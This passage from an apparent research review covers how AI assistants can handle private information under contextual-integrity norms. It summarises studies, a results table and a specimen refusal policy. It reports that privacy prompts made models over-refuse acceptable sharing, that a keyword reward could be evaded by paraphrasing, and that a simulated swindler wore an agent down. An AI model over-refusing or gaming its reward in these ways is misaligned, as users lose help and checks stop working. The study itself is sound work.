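In practice this means the assistant has to withhold good news as well as bad. If it told the employer that Anna is well, refusing to answer about the next person would suggest that they are ill. It also has to use the same wording and take about the same time whatever the record contains, and respond in the same way to follow-up questions and to names with no record. Exceptions can also reveal information. If patients could authorise the assistant to confirm that they are healthy, most healthy patients might do so, and employers would infer that the others are ill.

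The safest way to meet these conditions is to decide whether access is allowed before retrieving the information. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks permission before it fetches a document's contents. The paper points out that even the order of search results can leak information if a system ranks sensitive documents before checking who may see them.

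Their system still needs a rule for what to say after a denial. In their invented clinic, only doctors may read ten especially sensitive records, on topics such as mental health, substance use and HIV. If the assistant gives a nurse the rest of a patient's file but says it is withholding one document, the nurse can guess what sort of document it is. If the assistant doesn't mention the document, the nurse may think the file is complete and miss a dangerous drug interaction. A standard notice on every patient's file, saying that some kinds of record are available only to doctors, would avoid both problems.

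For public figures, the scope of a refusal rule should depend on the person's role, not on what a search finds. If an assistant discusses ministers' health freely but cites privacy whenever it finds something embarrassing, users can infer from a refusal that it found something.

### Methods for building context into the decision

Researchers have tried to make models apply norms of this kind, mostly in assistants that hold someone's files. An early attempt, *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), had a model fill in web forms for invented people. For each field, a supervising model first listed the features of the information flow on an "information flow card" and then decided whether to share the item. Another model then filled in the field.

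The cards worked better than telling a single model to withhold whatever seemed inappropriate, but most of the gain came from having a separate supervisor. With Gemini Ultra, a supervisor that gave only a yes or no cut improper disclosures from 21% to 3%, and adding the card cut them to 1%. The card helped more with useful answers, raising the share of necessary fields filled correctly from 82% to 86%. The same model filled about 94% correctly with no privacy protection, so even the best design reduced the number of correct answers. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* later described a similar check, PrivacyChecker, packaged as a small module that developers can add to an agent.

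**Prompting and reinforcement learning.** Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, first used a prompt that told a model to go through each personal detail and explain whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then trained models to do this well. A reply in the right format earned

reward = (share of required details included) − (share of restricted details included).

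A model that shares everything or nothing gets a reward of 0, so a model can earn a positive reward only by telling the two kinds of detail apart. The reward is another form of the two-sided measure *a* + *d* − 1.

The reward is coarse, as Lan (2026) acknowledges in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation that includes this work. The reward is based on keywords, so a model could presumably avoid the penalty for "cancer" by writing that Anna is having chemotherapy. GPT-4 also wrote the training cases and determined which details were restricted, so the models were trained on GPT-4's version of the norms. The training still helped on PrivacyLens, whose cases were annotated by people. Among helpful responses from a small Qwen model, the share that leaked something fell from 52% to 46% with the prompt and to 34% with training, with no loss of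 helpfulness.

A vaguer reminder about privacy can do more harm than good. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether it was acceptable to share information in several hundred cases, half of which called for sharing. On one set of cases, adding a request to consider privacy norms cut the share of acceptable flows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved from 75% to 33%. The model had approved almost no unacceptable flows without the reminder, so there was little room for improvement. The abstract of CIMemories, which Schneier reprints in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, reports a similar problem in which models told to be careful about privacy tended to share everything or nothing.

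**Asking for missing context.** Yi and colleagues found that many of the models' errors came from gaps in the description. In one case, an agent was about to send clients' insurance information to a coworker on Slack. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, assuming that the coworker was entitled to it and the channel was secure. When the researchers filled in such gaps, the models' judgements improved, and details about consent usually helped most. People also agreed more with one another about the clearer cases.

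This supports letting an assistant ask "Has Anna agreed to this?" before it decides. But the researchers wrote the extra details to fit the answer they already considered correct, and assumed that the user was honest. A former partner could falsely reply that Anna has agreed. Clarifying questions are therefore most useful when the user wants the right result, or when the assistant can check the reply against a record.

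**Training on people's judgements.** In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of responses from AI agents, marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and explained why. During training, a judging model read these explanations before comparing new responses to the same task, so it could apply people's reasons as well as their verdicts. The researchers also penalised very short responses, because a model can avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

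They compared this with Lan and colleagues' keyword reward on three small models. On all three, their own method produced more responses without either kind of error. On Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, for example, the share of such responses rose from 19% to 33% with their method and to 22% with the keyword reward. Two thirds of responses still contained an error, but the researchers had selected tasks on which models were known to leak.

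Thornton and colleagues moved the decision from the model to a conventional program that sits between the assistant and the documents. The program compares the requester's role, the setting in which that role applies and the requester's assigned patients with a label on each document. It refuses access unless the policy clearly permits it. Because the program never reads the user's message, no explanation given there can change its decision.

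The program enforced its policy without error on 2,520 combinations of requester and document, but this shows only that the researchers built it correctly. When language models wrote the labels, they identified how sensitive a document was in 78% to 86% of cases, but some matched the researchers' list of who should receive it in as few as 23%. This fits the idea that models recognise sensitive topics more reliably than proper recipients. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers wrote the lists themselves and a clinic could reasonably have chosen different ones.

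The table compares improper disclosures and helpfulness before and after each change. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Change | Improper disclosures | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flow cards instead of self-censoring, Gemini Ultra | 21% → 1% of fields to be withheld | 79% → 86% of necessary fields correct |
| Reasoning prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% → 20% of responses | 2.75 → 2.31 out of 3 |
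| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 25% of tasks | 63% → 67% of tasks with every required detail |
| Privacy instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% → 23% of responses | 11% → 17% left out something needed |
| Training on people's judgements, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56% → 29% of responses | 53% → 51% left out something needed |
| Outside program, with GPT-5.4 writing the labels instead of people | 0 → 9 of 2,261 forbidden flows | 0 → 100 of 259 permitted flows blocked |

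Privacy instructions usually make a model more cautious about everything, including information it should share. Training that rewards both correct sharing and correct withholding can avoid this, but the model still makes many errors. A separate program that controls access to documents gives the strongest protection where an organisation can identify its users and label its documents. It does not protect against the model revealing facts it learned in training or inventing details. It also grants access to whole documents, so a billing clerk who is allowed to see a code on a page also sees the diagnosis beside it.

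### Who should set the norms?

All these methods require someone to decide which information flows are acceptable, and developers now do much of this. They know their products and can change rules quickly, but they also benefit from giving users answers and avoiding bad publicity. In a comment to the US government, Shvartzshnaider argued that companies must study people's expectations rather than simply dictate privacy controls.

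Studying people's expectations does not give refusal rules a principled basis if companies can shape those expectations. Noah Apthorpe warned the 2026 symposium about "context gaming", in which an organisation manipulates what users expect until a questionable information flow seems normal. *Trojan Horse*, a law article, predicts that even neutral judges who applied contextual integrity would generally side with companies against individuals. If assistants answer questions about private people for five years, a survey may well find that the public now expects it. Researchers should therefore record people's expectations before a product becomes common, and give little weight to acceptance that the product has caused.

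Law has more legitimacy and can protect unpopular minorities. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, train models to reason about legal compliance, partly because they think current safeguards rely too much on matching sensitive patterns. Law can also settle questions that divide ordinary people. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues added legal requirements to their raters' judgements, the number of details labelled necessary rose from 50 to 87, and the number labelled unsure fell from 232 to 185. But Thornton and colleagues note that American health privacy law doesn't specify which nurse in a clinic may open which patient's record. Models also apply the law unreliably. The most accurate model that Thornton and colleagues tested matched the court's view on 88% of 214 information flows from court cases, but it approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

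Surveys and paid annotators can fill the gaps the law leaves, but people disagree. Pairs of PrivacyAlign's annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether a response leaked something. A majority vote hides the minority view, which may belong to the people with the most to lose.

A citizen panel could weigh power, fairness and the purposes of medicine, which requires discussion that a survey doesn't allow. Its members, chosen at random and joined by people such as patients and survivors of stalking, would hear evidence and argue before voting. A survey can still help to find the existing norm, the fifth step of Nissenbaum's procedure. But panels are slow, whoever chooses the evidence can influence the outcome, and a panel in Germany can't represent users in Singapore.

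The most defensible arrangement would divide the work. Law would set the minimum protection, and surveys would supply the everyday norms on which most people agree. Panels would decide cases where opinion is split, no norm exists, or the usual norm may harm a minority. Hospitals and other institutions would decide who counts as treating which patient. Developers would turn the results into rules, publish them with reasons, and report how often their models break them. Developers would still have much discretion, but outsiders could see how they used it.

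### Fixed rules or judgement?

Simple rules have advantages. Anna can know in advance that an assistant won't give out her address, whoever asks and however they phrase it. In Ebead and colleagues' simulation, a swindler wore down the holder of a Social Security number over seven messages, which wouldn't work against a fixed rule. Rules also give the same result each time. When Thornton and colleagues had models label the same 105 documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between runs. And if a rule ignores what a record says, a refusal reveals nothing about the record's contents.

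A fixed rule can depend on who receives the information, as the outside program's policy does. Critics of fixed rules usually have in mind rules about topics, such as "never discuss illness", which do block the nurse. Whether to use rules or judgement is therefore a separate question from whether to base refusals on topics or norms.

Fixed rules still fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. A policy that gives records only to doctors assigned to a patient would deny them to the doctor who finds Anna unconscious in a corridor. It would also let a former partner find out when her appointment ends if nobody had thought to protect appointment times. The emergency needs an explicit exception, with a log that someone reviews afterwards. A model's judgement is valuable in the case of the former partner, because the model may detect threats in the conversation that no rule mentions.

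These cases suggest that where the harm could be serious, judgement should be allowed to tighten a rule but never loosen it. A persuasive user could then only make the assistant more cautious. This would cause some wrong refusals, which developers would also have to count. The extra caution should depend only on the conversation, not on the record, or a refusal would again reveal something about what the record contains.

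### A specimen policy

A short policy along these lines might read as follows.

1. Before looking for an answer, decide whether this user may have this kind of information about this person. You may check whether the person holds public office, but what you might find must not affect the decision.
2. If you can't verify who is asking, don't give out a private person's diagnosis, sexual orientation or home address. To a health question, say: "I don't discuss private people's health, whether or not I have any information about it." Say the same about healthy people and people who don't exist.
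3. For people in public office, report well-sourced published facts that bear on the office. If you find none, say: "I found no reliable information about that."
4. Give out contact details that people have published for enquiries, and say where they come from. If you can't find them, say: "I don't know." Don't guess.
5. Where an institution has verified the user, follow its access rules. If a user is entitled to an answer that the record lacks, say: "The record doesn't say." If the user isn't entitled to it, say: "I can't discuss this patient with you. Please ask the ward manager." Use those words for every patient.
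6. Help users who talk about their own friends and relatives, but don't add or infer private facts about them.
7. Become more cautious if the conversation suggests that someone is in danger. Don't disclose more because a user gives a reason you can't check.
8. Never say "I don't know" to hide something you know, and never cite privacy to hide that you don't know.
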